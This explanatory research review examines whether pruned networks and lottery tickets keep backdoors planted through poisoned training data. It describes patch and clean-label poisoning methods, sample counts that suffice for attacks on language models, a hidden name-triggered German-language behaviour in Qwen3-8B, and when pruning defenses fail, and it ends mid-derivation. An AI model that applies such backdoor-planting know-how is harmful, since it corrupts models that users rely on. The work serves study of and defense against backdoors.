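# Do lottery tickets and sparse networks inherit backdoors from poisoned training data?

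## What are backdoors, pruning and lottery tickets?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a neural network learns in training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern in an image or a phrase in a text. An attacker can plant one by altering a small part of the training data, without changing the training program. Engineers often make networks sparse by fixing most of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at zero, which saves memory and computing time. What happens to a backdoor in a sparse network depends on how engineers made the network sparse and which data they used.

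### Backdoor poisoning

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that recognized ordinary stop signs but classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The attacker in their paper has two goals. The network must stay accurate on ordinary inputs, because the user will test it on held-out data and reject it if it is inaccurate, and it must give the attacker's chosen output when the trigger, in this case the sticker, is present.

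A simple version uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quarantine*, poisoned 500 of these images (1%) by stamping a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the upper right corner and changing the label to a single target class. If that class is "bird", the stamped images show dogs, ships and trucks, all labelled "bird", and only the square is common to all of them. Training pushes the network to fit these images along with the other 49,500, and the easiest way is to learn that the square means "bird". The attacker can then stamp the square on any picture and get the answer "bird".

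The attack can work with a poisoning rate below 1%. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry planted a backdoor of this kind by poisoning about 75 CIFAR-10 training images, or 0.15%. For language models, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than the rate. In fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), that number largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

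Anyone who looks through the poisoned images will notice a truck labelled "bird". A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. But stamping the square on real birds is not enough, because the network can recognise a bird by its features and has little need to rely on the square to classify it. When Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the target class's images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for only one of the ten possible target classes.

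So they first made the birds hard to recognise. One method used a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class, and the other added a small perturbation that misleads a separately trained classifier. With 75 perturbed images, the attack exceeded 50% success for half the classes. Newer attacks need fewer images. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a trigger that attackers can write down as a formula, without any training of their own. It reached up to 95.72% success with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

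### How to tell that a backdoor is there

Write f for the trained network, x for a test input, y for its true class, T(x) for the same input with the trigger added, and t for the target class. Three rates describe the result:

- **Attack success rate:** the probability that f(T(x)) = t, given y ≠ t.
- **Clean accuracy:** the probability that f(x) = y.
- **Untriggered target rate:** the probability that f(x) = t, given y ≠ t.

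Turner and colleagues include the condition y ≠ t in their definition of attack success. This excludes real birds, because a model without a backdoor can also label a stamped bird "bird". Chen and colleagues instead divide by the total number of test images. If that total includes real birds, a perfect classifier that ignores the square still has an attack success rate of 10%.

The untriggered target rate guards against a worse confusion, which is mistaking a broken network for a backdoored one. A broken network that answers "bird" to everything has an attack success rate of 100%, but it has no backdoor, because the square doesn't change its answers. We can detect this from its untriggered target rate, which is also 100%.

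High clean accuracy limits how often a network can misclassify images as the target class when the trigger is absent. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 9,000 of them outside the target class. A network with 92% clean accuracy gets 800 images wrong, so even if it assigned all 800 to the target class, its untriggered target rate would be 800/9,000, or 8.9%. At 11% clean accuracy, the rate could be as high as 98.9%. Very sparse networks can fall to that accuracy, and their attack success rate then means little without the untriggered target rate.

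A related problem arises with text, where even a model trained on clean data can give triggered sentences the attacker's label. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied attacks whose trigger is a writing style, testing a clean model and a poisoned one on the same triggered sentences. For film reviews rewritten as poetry, the poisoned version of the language model BERT gave the attacker's label 93.35% of the time, but the clean version did so 79.45% of the time. Some of the rewriting had confused the model, and some had changed what the review meant. With a conventional inserted trigger, the rates were 100% for the poisoned model and 8.92% for the clean one. Shen and colleagues therefore subtract the clean model's rate from the poisoned model's to measure an attack's strength.

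That subtraction detects triggers that mislead any model, and the untriggered target rate detects models that favour the target class whatever the input, so a careful study needs both. In *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measure attack success with and without the trigger and train a matched clean model for every configuration. *MEGen* (2024) calls the untriggered rate the "false triggered rate" and reports at most 1.4% for its own attack on a language model.

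### Pruning

Pruning means removing weights from a network, in practice by fixing them at zero. The share of weights at zero is the network's sparsity. (Papers differ on this: Frankle and Carbin, whose work comes up below, use "sparsity" for the share of weights that remain.)

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole units. In an image network the unit is usually a channel, a map of the image that the network computes with one small block of weights called a filter. Removing a channel removes its whole filter, which leaves a smaller network that ordinary hardware runs faster. Unstructured pruning keeps the network's original shape and sets the removed weights to zero. According to Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021) in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, this starts to speed up a device at about 60% sparsity.

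The most common way to prune individual weights is magnitude pruning, which removes those with the smallest absolute values. If θ is the list of all the weights, the mask m is a list of the same length with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove. The pruned network is m ⊙ θ, the entry-by-entry product of the two lists. For example, if θ = (0.5, −0.1, 0.8) and m = (1, 0, 1), then m ⊙ θ = (0.5, 0, 0.8).

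Iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding applies the rule in rounds. In the form that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave it, with the common choice of 20% per round, it runs as follows:

1. Give the dense network random starting weights θ₀, and set every entry of the mask m to 1.
2. Train the network for k steps and save the weights, θₖ. If k is 0, these are the starting weights.
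3. Train m ⊙ θₖ to the end of the normal training schedule.
4. Among the weights that remain, find the 20% with the smallest absolute values and set their mask entries to 0.
5. Rewind: return the surviving weights to their saved values, which gives m ⊙ θₖ with the new, sparser mask.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the network is as sparse as desired.

After each round, the procedure ranks the trained weights and then discards them, passing only the mask and the saved θₖ to the next round. A variant called learning rate rewinding, which *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes alongside the original, keeps the trained weights and resets only the schedule for the size of the training steps. This difference matters a lot for backdoors, because weights that are not reset retain the effects of training on the poisoned images.

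Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so a share of 0.8ⁿ is left after n rounds. That is 10.7% after ten rounds and about 0.05% after thirty-four. In ResNet-20, a small image network with about 274,000 weights, about 29,400 weights remain after ten rounds and about 139 after thirty-four. Every round adds a full training run. Ma and colleagues count 11 rounds and 1,760 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach roughly 90% sparsity at 160 epochs a round. Thirty-four rounds at that rate would take 5,440 epochs.

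### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Engineers had long known that they could prune a trained network heavily without losing accuracy, but the resulting sparse networks were hard to train from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when reset to those starting weights and trained alone, reaches at least the dense network's test accuracy in at most the same number of steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

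Their evidence came from iterative magnitude pruning with k = 0. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, tickets from a small network still matched the dense network's accuracy with 3.6% of the weights left. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random starting weights. Those networks fell below the dense network's accuracy with 21.1% of the weights left, so the mask alone could not explain the result.

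They also conjectured that ordinary training works by finding and training a well-initialised subnetwork inside the dense network, but said they had not tested this. The conjecture is stronger than the hypothesis, though people often conflate the two. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an introduction for newcomers, calls the conjecture the "lottery ticket hypothesis" because its author found others using the name that way.

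Frankle and Carbin's original method failed on two deeper image networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, at the standard learning rate (the size of the training steps). They found winning tickets only when they lowered the rate or raised it gradually at the start of training. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) suggested that sparse networks are especially sensitive to noise early in training, and that rewinding the weights to a point slightly after the start of training helps.

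Frankle and colleagues then tested this directly. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, with the images in different random orders, and measured the error at points along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. They called the network stable if the error stayed flat along that line, meaning the order had made no real difference. At high sparsity, tickets reached full accuracy only when they were stable. The small MNIST network was stable from the start. ResNet-20 tickets became stable 0.8% of the way through training, and tickets of the larger ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet photographs, after 5.5%. Rewound to the very start, a ResNet-20 ticket with 16.8% of its weights lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy and did no better than the same mask with fresh random weights. This is why the algorithm rewinds to a chosen point k instead of always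 to the start. Chen and colleagues, for example, rewind to epoch 3.

Researchers disagreed about whether a rewound network is still a winning ticket. Frankle and colleagues called such networks "matching" instead, because weights from step k are not random. Ma and colleagues argued that earlier work had often trained the dense network badly, which made it too easy to match. With a small learning rate and about 78 epochs, a dense ResNet-20 reached 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a ticket at 91.4% sparsity came close, with 87.1%. With 160 epochs, the dense network rose to 89.6% and the ticket only to 87.4%. A standard learning rate took the dense network to 92.3%. Ma and colleagues reserved "jackpot" for tickets that match the best-trained dense network and also clearly beat the same mask with fresh weights, and they found no clear case. In 2024, *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* still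 listed the lack of an agreed experimental setting as an obstacle.

For backdoors, whether a sparse network counts as a lottery ticket matters less than how it was trained. A sparse network whose accuracy is two points below the dense network's can still respond to a trigger, but comparing the two is fair only if both were trained adequately. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) report experiments suggesting that tickets retrain towards the same regions of solutions that the dense network had already found. They conclude that pruning could not have found these tickets without the dense training. If they are right, the pruning mask holds information about the dense network's training data, including any poisoned images.

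### Three routes to a sparse network

A lottery ticket gets its mask from dense training, then trains again with the remaining weights reset to their early values. Sparse training from scratch skips the dense stage and starts with a mask that either stays fixed or changes during training (dynamic sparse training). Pruning after training, the usual practice for deployment, removes weights from a trained dense network and keeps the trained values of the rest, often with some further training to recover accuracy.

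Poisoned data can affect a sparse network through its mask, its weights, or both. In a model pruned after training, both come from a full training run on the poisoned data. A network trained from scratch with a fixed random mask can pick up the backdoor only through its weights, because the mask doesn't depend on any data. The lottery ticket procedure uses data twice, once to find the mask and once to train the ticket, and the two datasets can differ. For example, someone might reuse a published mask to avoid the computation needed to find one, and Frankle and colleagues cite work in which tickets transferred between image tasks.

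The data used to find the mask and the data used for retraining can each be clean or poisoned, which gives four experiments. When the mask comes from poisoned data and the retraining data are clean, the result depends on the rewind point. Weights saved at epoch 3 of a poisoned run have already been trained on every poisoned image three times, so a backdoor that survives retraining could come from the weights rather than the mask. A strict test of the mask therefore rewinds to step 0, before the weights have been trained on any poisoned data.

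| | Retraining on clean data | Retraining on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| **Mask found on clean data** | Control: the attacker has had no access, so any response to the trigger is a baseline | Can a sparse network learn a backdoor when its mask was chosen without one? |
| **Mask found on poisoned data** | Can the mask, or the rewound weights, carry the backdoor into clean training? | Does a trojan ticket, the product of iterative magnitude pruning on poisoned data, learn the backdoor again? |

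## How could removing weights keep, strengthen or remove a backdoor?

Magnitude pruning removes small weights regardless of what they do. Its effect on a backdoor therefore depends on whether the weights that respond to the trigger are larger or smaller than those used for the real task. Both cases can occur even in a classifier with two weights.

### A classifier with two weights

Suppose each input has two coordinates. The clean inputs are (1, 0), labeled +, and (−1, 0), labeled −, so the first coordinate decides the class. The trigger adds c to the second coordinate. The attacker applies the trigger to negative examples and changes their label, which puts (−1, c) into the training set with the label +.

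The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers + if the score is positive and − if it is negative. Assume training finds the smallest weights, measured by w₁² + w₂², that give every + example a score of at least 1 and every − example a score of at most −1. Each clean input then requires w₁ ≥ 1. The poisoned input requires −w₁ + c·w₂ ≥ 1, so w₂ must be at least (1 + w₁)/c. The smallest solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2/c.

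That gives (1, 2) for a faint trigger with c = 1, and (1, 0.5) for a strong one with c = 4. The trigger has to outweigh the first coordinate, and a faint trigger needs a large weight to do it. Now remove the smaller weight in each case:

| | Weights | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (−1, 0) | Score of (−1, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1, before pruning | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| c = 1, after pruning | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
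| c = 4, before pruning | (1, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| c = 4, after pruning | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Pruning removes the backdoor and leaves the task intact when the trigger is strong, but it removes the task and keeps the backdoor when the trigger is faint. In the faint case, both clean inputs score 0 after pruning, so the classifier can't tell them apart. The triggered input scores 2 instead of 1 because the task weight no longer contributes −1. The backdoor is also stronger in practice, because a smaller trigger now works. If the attacker adds only 0.4 instead of 1, the score before pruning is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 and the attack fails, but after pruning the score is 0.8 and the attack succeeds.

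Pruning can also leave both the task and the backdoor intact if the network has weights that neither needs. For example, if the inputs have a third coordinate that is always zero, the smallest solution gives that coordinate a weight of 0. Magnitude pruning removes this weight first, which doesn't change any of the network's answers.

The result also depends on which data produced the mask. On clean data alone, the smallest solution is (1, 0), and pruning removes the second weight. If someone then retrains with this mask on poisoned data, the inputs (−1, 0) and (−1, c) get the same score, −w₁, however large c is, so the classifier can't learn the trigger. With enough mislabelled examples, it might start answering + to both inputs, but that would make it less accurate on clean inputs without creating a backdoor, since its answer still wouldn't depend on the trigger.

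### Why real networks need not behave this way

In the example, the trigger has its own weight. In a real network, each weight usually helps detect many features, and each feature depends on many weights. A mask found on clean photographs will keep weights that respond to edges and corners, because birds and trucks have those too. Retraining on poisoned images could combine these weights into a detector for a small square, so a clean mask offers no guarantee like the one above.

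*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a trigger as shifting an image classifier's internal representation of an image in a certain direction, into a region that the network assigns to the target class. Other changes to the image can cause a similar shift, so patterns that the attacker never used can activate the same backdoor. The direction involves many weights, so removing one of them may not block the shift.

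Research on shortcuts has produced similar results. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but doesn't define the class, and a trigger is a shortcut that someone planted on purpose. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) used retraining experiments on vision models and found that no single layer held the shortcut. Earlier layers mostly helped encode it, while later layers were mostly responsible for losing the real feature.

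Some backdoors share their neurons with the ordinary task. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. It removed the neurons that fired least on clean inputs until clean accuracy fell by four points. Attack success didn't change in three of the settings. The largest drops elsewhere were 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 14 and 27. The paper suggests that the network learned the trigger with neurons that clean samples already used, leaving no dormant neurons to remove. In *ToxScreen*, one language-model backdoor was likewise at least as spread out as the model's general capability.

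The strengthening in the two-weight example has a counterpart in real networks. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) pruned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks by removing neurons that were inactive on clean data. For the BadNets patch, clean accuracy fell from 91.82% to 82.52% while attack success rose from 93.79% to 97.22%. For an attack that blends a whole picture faintly into each image, clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 81.25% and attack success rose from 97.71% to 99.31%. But they don't report the untriggered target rate. At 82.52% clean accuracy it could be as high as 19.4%, so part of the rise might come from the damaged network assigning more images to the target class with or without the patch.

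### How the clean data affect the trigger's weight

The two-weight example also assumed that the classifier must use the trigger to fit the training data. If it trains only on the poisoned example, with a very faint trigger of c = 0.1, the smallest solution is about (−0.99, 0.10). This classifier gets the right label almost entirely from the first coordinate, and would also label (−1, 0) as +. Adding the clean inputs rules this out and changes the solution to (1, 20), which increases the trigger's weight two-hundredfold even though the poisoned example is the same.

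Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found an effect of this kind in several trained models. In one experiment they fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits the attacker had not poisoned, and the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%, while without the patch it was at most 0.3%. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast between clean and patched images of 0 to 4, not from the amount of data. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch almost always produced a 7 with or without the extra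 data.

They explain this with a regression that has one weight for the task and one for the trigger, and a penalty on large weights. The share of the attacker's behaviour that appears on a triggered input outside the training task is

L = 1 / (1 + s/p + s/(r + q·n)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The penalty on the task's weight has the same effect as r extra examples without the behaviour, and the penalty on the trigger's weight has the same effect as s of them. Clarke and colleagues assume that r is much smaller than s, because the task is a much larger feature than the trigger. With their illustrative values, r = 50 and s = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to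 0.76.

The corresponding experiment used the language model Qwen3-8B and a hidden tendency to answer in German whenever the prompt contained the name Michael. With the same quantities of data, the rate of German answers rose from 0% to 72.0%. The regression fails in one respect, because another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean data.

An ordinary poisoned training set has plenty of contrast between images with and without the trigger. In the CIFAR-10 attack with the stamped square, the network sees thousands of unstamped dogs, ships and trucks with their correct labels, so it should learn to rely on the square. But the resulting weights could be large or small, and magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones.

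### Pruning forgets rare examples, and poisoned examples are rare

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues showed that a pruned network could keep nearly all of its overall accuracy but do much worse on a small part of the data, including images from underrepresented groups and atypical or noisy images. Poisoned images are both underrepresented, at 500 out of 50,000, and atypical, such as a truck labeled "bird". This suggests that the backdoor might be among the first things pruning removes.

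Later work has strengthened the finding about rare data. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned two kinds of image network trained on chest X-rays and on photographs of skin lesions. They tried magnitude pruning, random pruning and two methods that use gradients to choose which weights to remove, at sparsities up to 95%. The most common X-ray label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88, or 0.11% of the training set. With all four methods, the rarer classes generally began losing accuracy at lower sparsity and lost more of it. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns common diseases in several redundant ways and rare ones through fewer connections, which pruning is more likely to cut.

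Rarity may not be the whole cause, however. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) traces the unequal drops in accuracy to differences between groups in the gradients and in the curvature of the loss. Groups tend to tolerate pruning well if the network classifies them accurately and they lie far from the boundary where its answer would change. Pruning could therefore leave the classification of a rare example unchanged if the example lies far from that boundary, as triggered images might.

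The usual explanation is that all the poisoned images share one simple pattern, the trigger, so the network can learn a single rule instead of memorising 500 separate exceptions. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) showed that a network can memorise one predictive pattern for a whole class, and gave this as the reason why poisoning a small share of the data is enough to plant a backdoor. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the training loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones for all nine attacks tested, which suggested that the backdoor was easier to learn.

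If this answer is right, pruning should make a network forget wrong labels that have no pattern in common. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) gave random wrong labels to a share of the training images and then applied iterative magnitude pruning with learning rate rewinding. With 15% to 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the dense VGG-16 image network had a training loss only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on the mislabelled images than on the others. At the sparsity that gave the best test accuracy, the gap was 1.38 to 2.97. The pruned network had largely stopped fitting the wrong labels, and its test accuracy improved as a result. Similarly, *SNIP* (2018) found that a network at 99% sparsity fitted the true labels of handwritten digits but could not fit randomly shuffled ones. Pruning also seems to reduce the memorisation of text. *Fewer Heads,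 Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that language models repeat less of their training text word for word as more of their attention heads (units that relate words to one another) are removed.

Lighter pruning can do the opposite. When ResNet-20 kept more than about 10% of its weights, its loss on the mislabelled images was slightly lower than the dense network's, perhaps because each round of pruning adds more training. *Sparse Double Descent* (2022) also describes a range of sparsity in which pruning makes overfitting worse, and under noisy labels the benefit appears at high sparsity. The pruning method matters too. In *No Free Prune* (2024), masks from iterative magnitude pruning let a network memorise more noisy examples than other masks of the same size.

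The other half of the prediction is that pruning should spare simple shared patterns. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) supports this for language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The pruned models did better on easy test examples, which a model could answer from a shortcut, than on hard ones, which it could not. The gap was 16.1 percentage points at 40% sparsity and 22.7 points at 85%.

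But a trigger isn't always easy to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it. Models can rely more on a feature that is easier to extract, even when it predicts the label less well. A small patch may be hard to extract even though it predicts the attacker's label perfectly. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that networks learned poisoned images faster than clean ones in most cases, but more slowly in some runs with the BadNets patch. This is probably because the random shifts and crops used in training disturb such a small patch. The backdoor still reached a high attack success rate in the end.

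*BackdoorBench* also counted how often a network forgot a training image, meaning that it classified the image according to its label in one epoch and got it wrong in the next. With the blended-picture attack, the network forgot poisoned images more often than clean ones when the poisoned images were few or the trigger was faint, and less often only when both the poisoning rate and the trigger strength were high enough. This forgetting happened during training, before any pruning, but it suggests that some backdoors resemble rare exceptions more than the usual answer implies. It also shows a limit of the two-weight example. Training there always fits the poisoned example, so a faint trigger always gets a large weight, whereas a real network may learn a faint trigger only partly.

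A direct test would give 500 images the same wrong label, once with the same square added to each image and once without, and compare how well the pruned network retains that label in each case at every sparsity. No published study seems to have done this. The random-label experiments come close, but they used far more wrong labels than a typical attack and spread them over all the classes.

### How large are the weights in backdoored neurons?

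In the two-weight example, the outcome depended on which weight was larger. Two studies have measured something similar in trained networks. Zhu and colleagues took the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a CIFAR-10 network and measured how much each neuron's activation changed when they added the trigger to an image. They compared this change with the neuron's weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The two were highly correlated across ten attacks, so the neurons that responded most to the trigger tended to have the largest norms.

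In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) set one filter at a time to zero in ResNet-18 networks backdoored by six attacks, and recorded how much the loss rose on clean and triggered images. Some filters mattered only for triggered images, some only for clean images, some for both and some for neither. Among filters that mattered equally for clean images, most of those that served the backdoor had larger norms than the rest.

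Their explanation involves weight decay, a standard part of training that steadily shrinks every weight, so that only weights that help reduce the loss stay large. A filter that serves the backdoor keeps extra weights for it, in addition to any it uses for clean images. Li and colleagues assume that these two sets of weights are separate even when one filter does both jobs. They didn't measure this, and the spiking-network result above gives some reason to doubt it.

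If backdoor weights are large, magnitude pruning should tend to keep them, as it does in the two-weight example with c = 1. But Li and colleagues compare filters that contribute equally to the clean task. A backdoor filter can be larger than a clean filter in that comparison and still be smaller than the filters the task mainly depends on. The correlation that Zhu and colleagues found does not have this condition, so it is closer to what magnitude pruning uses, but it covers only one layer.

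Both studies also measured whole neurons or filters, while lottery-ticket pruning ranks individual weights, so a filter's norm alone doesn't show how many of its weights would survive pruning. For example, a filter with a single weight of 1 and a filter with a hundred weights of 0.1 both have a norm of 1, but a pruning threshold of 0.2 would keep the first filter's only weight and remove all hundred from the second.

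The pattern has exceptions. According to Li and colleagues, two more elaborate attacks, DFST and LIRA, in which the attacker also controls training, can produce backdoor filters that have small norms and so look redundant. The link between norm and importance is also weaker in networks trained with little weight decay or not fully trained.

The most important exception for realistic attacks is a low poisoning rate. Zhu and colleagues measured their correlation at a poisoning rate of 5%, and Li and colleagues used 10% by default. Li and colleagues report that backdoor neurons blend in with clean ones at 1% or less. Their own method, which looks for filters that are large relative to their contribution to the clean task, also worked less well with fewer poisoned images. With 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it cut the attack success of the BadNets patch from 100% to 0.47% and lowered clean accuracy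 by 0.3 points. With 250, it cut attack success from 99.05% to 10.40% and lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points. A backdoor can therefore work almost perfectly without weights that stand out by their size.

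## Does a lottery ticket retrained on poisoned data learn the backdoor again?

Even if pruning removes the weights that respond to a trigger, retraining on the same poisoned data can teach the network the backdoor again. Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this with two image networks. They removed up to 70% of the channels, and the attack worked about as well on the resulting tickets as on the dense networks. They also argued that benign and poisoned tickets share key neurons, and that a server could detect attackers by comparing masks. The attack success rates are credible, but the evidence for the shared neurons and the detector is weak.

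### Lottery tickets in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a model together without sharing their data. A central server sends the current weights to some of the clients. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data and sends back new weights, which the server averages. A malicious client can poison its own data and upload the resulting weights. The server never receives the data, so it averages these weights with the rest.

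Sending a whole network back and forth is slow over a phone connection. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *LotteryFL*, reduced the traffic by having each client send only its own lottery ticket. In each round, a client downloads the weights that its mask keeps and tests them on its own validation data. If the accuracy is above 50% and the client hasn't reached its target pruning rate (10%, 30% or 50%), it removes the smallest 20% of the weights and rewinds the rest to step 0. Then it trains for ten epochs and uploads the result. Unlike in ordinary iterative magnitude pruning, the server averages the weights between rounds.

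LotteryFL motivated Yin and colleagues' work, but they do not report how well the attack works in a running LotteryFL system. There, averaging would dilute the malicious client's weights, and an honest client would download only the malicious weights that its own mask keeps. If two unrelated masks each remove half the weights, only half of the honest client's ticket overlaps with the attacker's. The experiment therefore tests whether a client's own ticket can learn a backdoor, but not whether the backdoor would spread to other clients.

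### Early-bird tickets

Yin and colleagues also used a different kind of ticket from LotteryFL's. Iterative magnitude pruning, with its many training runs, is expensive on a small device. You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Drawing early-bird tickets*, found that they could choose which channels to remove early in a single run. Many image networks multiply each channel's output by a learned scale factor, and a channel with a factor near zero contributes little. The method works as follows:

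1. Train the dense network for one epoch.
2. Rank the channels by their scale factors and write down the mask that would remove the lowest, say, 70%.
3. Compute the share of positions where this mask differs from the previous epoch's mask.
4. Repeat until the last five of these differences are all below 0.1.
5. Remove the channels and train the smaller network to the end of a normal schedule.

In the CIFAR experiments, good tickets appeared as early as epoch 20 of 160. A VGG16 ticket drawn early, with 70% of the network's channels removed, reached 92.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.28% for a ticket drawn after full training.

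By default, the method keeps the partly trained weights instead of rewinding them. If Yin and colleagues followed this default and drew their tickets at around epoch 20, the weights had already been trained on every poisoned image about 20 times before retraining began. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* found that networks usually fit poisoned examples early, so these tickets may already have contained a working backdoor that retraining only had to preserve.

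The same pruning rate also removes more weights when it applies to channels than when it applies to individual weights. Most weights in an image network connect an input channel to an output channel, so removing 70% of the channels in every layer leaves about 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the weights. Removing 50% leaves about 25%, and removing 30% leaves about 49%. These figures are approximate because channels are ranked across the whole network, so some layers lose more than others. The CIFAR version of VGG16 has about 15 million weights, so 9% would be about 1.35 million, or 27 per training image, which is a lot of capacity for learning to recognize a small square as the trigger.

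### What happened to the attack

Yin and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data, using either a white square or a random square as the trigger. They drew tickets at pruning rates of 30%, 50% and 70% from VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a collection of the same size with 100 classes. Attack success barely changed between the dense networks and the sparsest tickets:

| Network and data | Attack success with no pruning | Attack success with 70% of channels removed | Change in points |
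|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 95.59% | 96.69% | +1.10 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 87.50% | 90.59% | +3.09 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 97.28% | 97.22% | −0.06 |

The table is good evidence that pruning didn't prevent the attack. Pruning strengthened the backdoor for the faint trigger in the two-weight example, but the three-point rise on CIFAR-100 is poor evidence that it did so here. The rise is too large to come from the choice of test images, since with 10,000 of them the standard error of a rate near 90% is only 0.3 points. But Yin and colleagues used a single random seed, so we don't know how much the rate would vary if they trained the same network again. Rates can vary a lot between seeds, which is why the standard errors in *Temporal Poisoning* were large.

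The attack was also easy to learn. A poisoning rate of 5% means 2,500 poisoned images, compared with 500 in the experiments of Chen and colleagues and about 75 in those of Turner and colleagues. *BackdoorBench* found that, for one attack, networks can forget poisoned images more easily when there are few of them. A ticket that learns a backdoor from 2,500 images might therefore fail to learn it from 75, especially after rewinding to the start.

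### Which network does the clean accuracy describe?

An attacker needs high clean accuracy and high attack success in the same network. Yin and colleagues describe finding the ticket's mask on poisoned data, then measuring clean accuracy after retraining on clean data and attack success after retraining on poisoned data. The two results therefore come from different networks that share a mask.

Yin and colleagues don't report the clean accuracy of the backdoored networks, which would put an upper limit on how often they predict the target class without the trigger. This omission probably doesn't overturn the main result, since a network retrained on 95% clean data is unlikely to label everything as the target class. The more serious omission is the attack success of the tickets retrained on clean data. They had apparently trained these networks already, and testing them on triggered images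 would have shown whether a backdoor can survive clean retraining.

However, the retraining may not have been clean. At a pruning rate of 0%, the mask removes no weights, so the benign and poisoned versions should have ended up identical if they started from the same random weights and trained on the same clean data with the same seed. Instead, the poisoned versions were 0.3 to 2.6 points less accurate. Either they started from weights already trained on poisoned images, or the retraining data were poisoned too.

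Whether the retraining data was clean or poisoned affects how to interpret the largest difference in clean accuracy between benign and poisoned tickets. On CIFAR-100, removing 70% of VGG16's channels lowered the benign ticket's accuracy by about 2 points and the poisoned ticket's by about 7. If the retraining data was clean, poisoning led to a worse mask or worse starting weights. Channels that respond to the trigger might have replaced channels needed for the real task, which would be a new kind of damage from poisoned data.

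If the retraining data was poisoned, a simpler explanation is that the small network had to fit the poisoned images as well as the real task. That could be especially hard on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 training images, so 2,500 poisoned images with the same label would outnumber the real members of the target class five to one. On CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 images, the real ones would still be in the majority. A loss of 7 points might also lead users to reject the network.

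### Do benign and poisoned tickets share neurons?

Yin and colleagues measured the share of channels that two tickets' masks either both keep or both remove. Benign and poisoned masks matched on 58% to 80% of channels, while benign masks matched each other on 100%. They took this to mean that the backdoor changes the ticket's structure, but that some key neurons serve both benign and poisoned tickets.

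However, two masks can agree on many positions by chance. Suppose each mask removes a random share p of the channels. Both remove a given channel with probability p², and both keep it with probability (1 − p)², so the expected agreement is

p² + (1 − p)².

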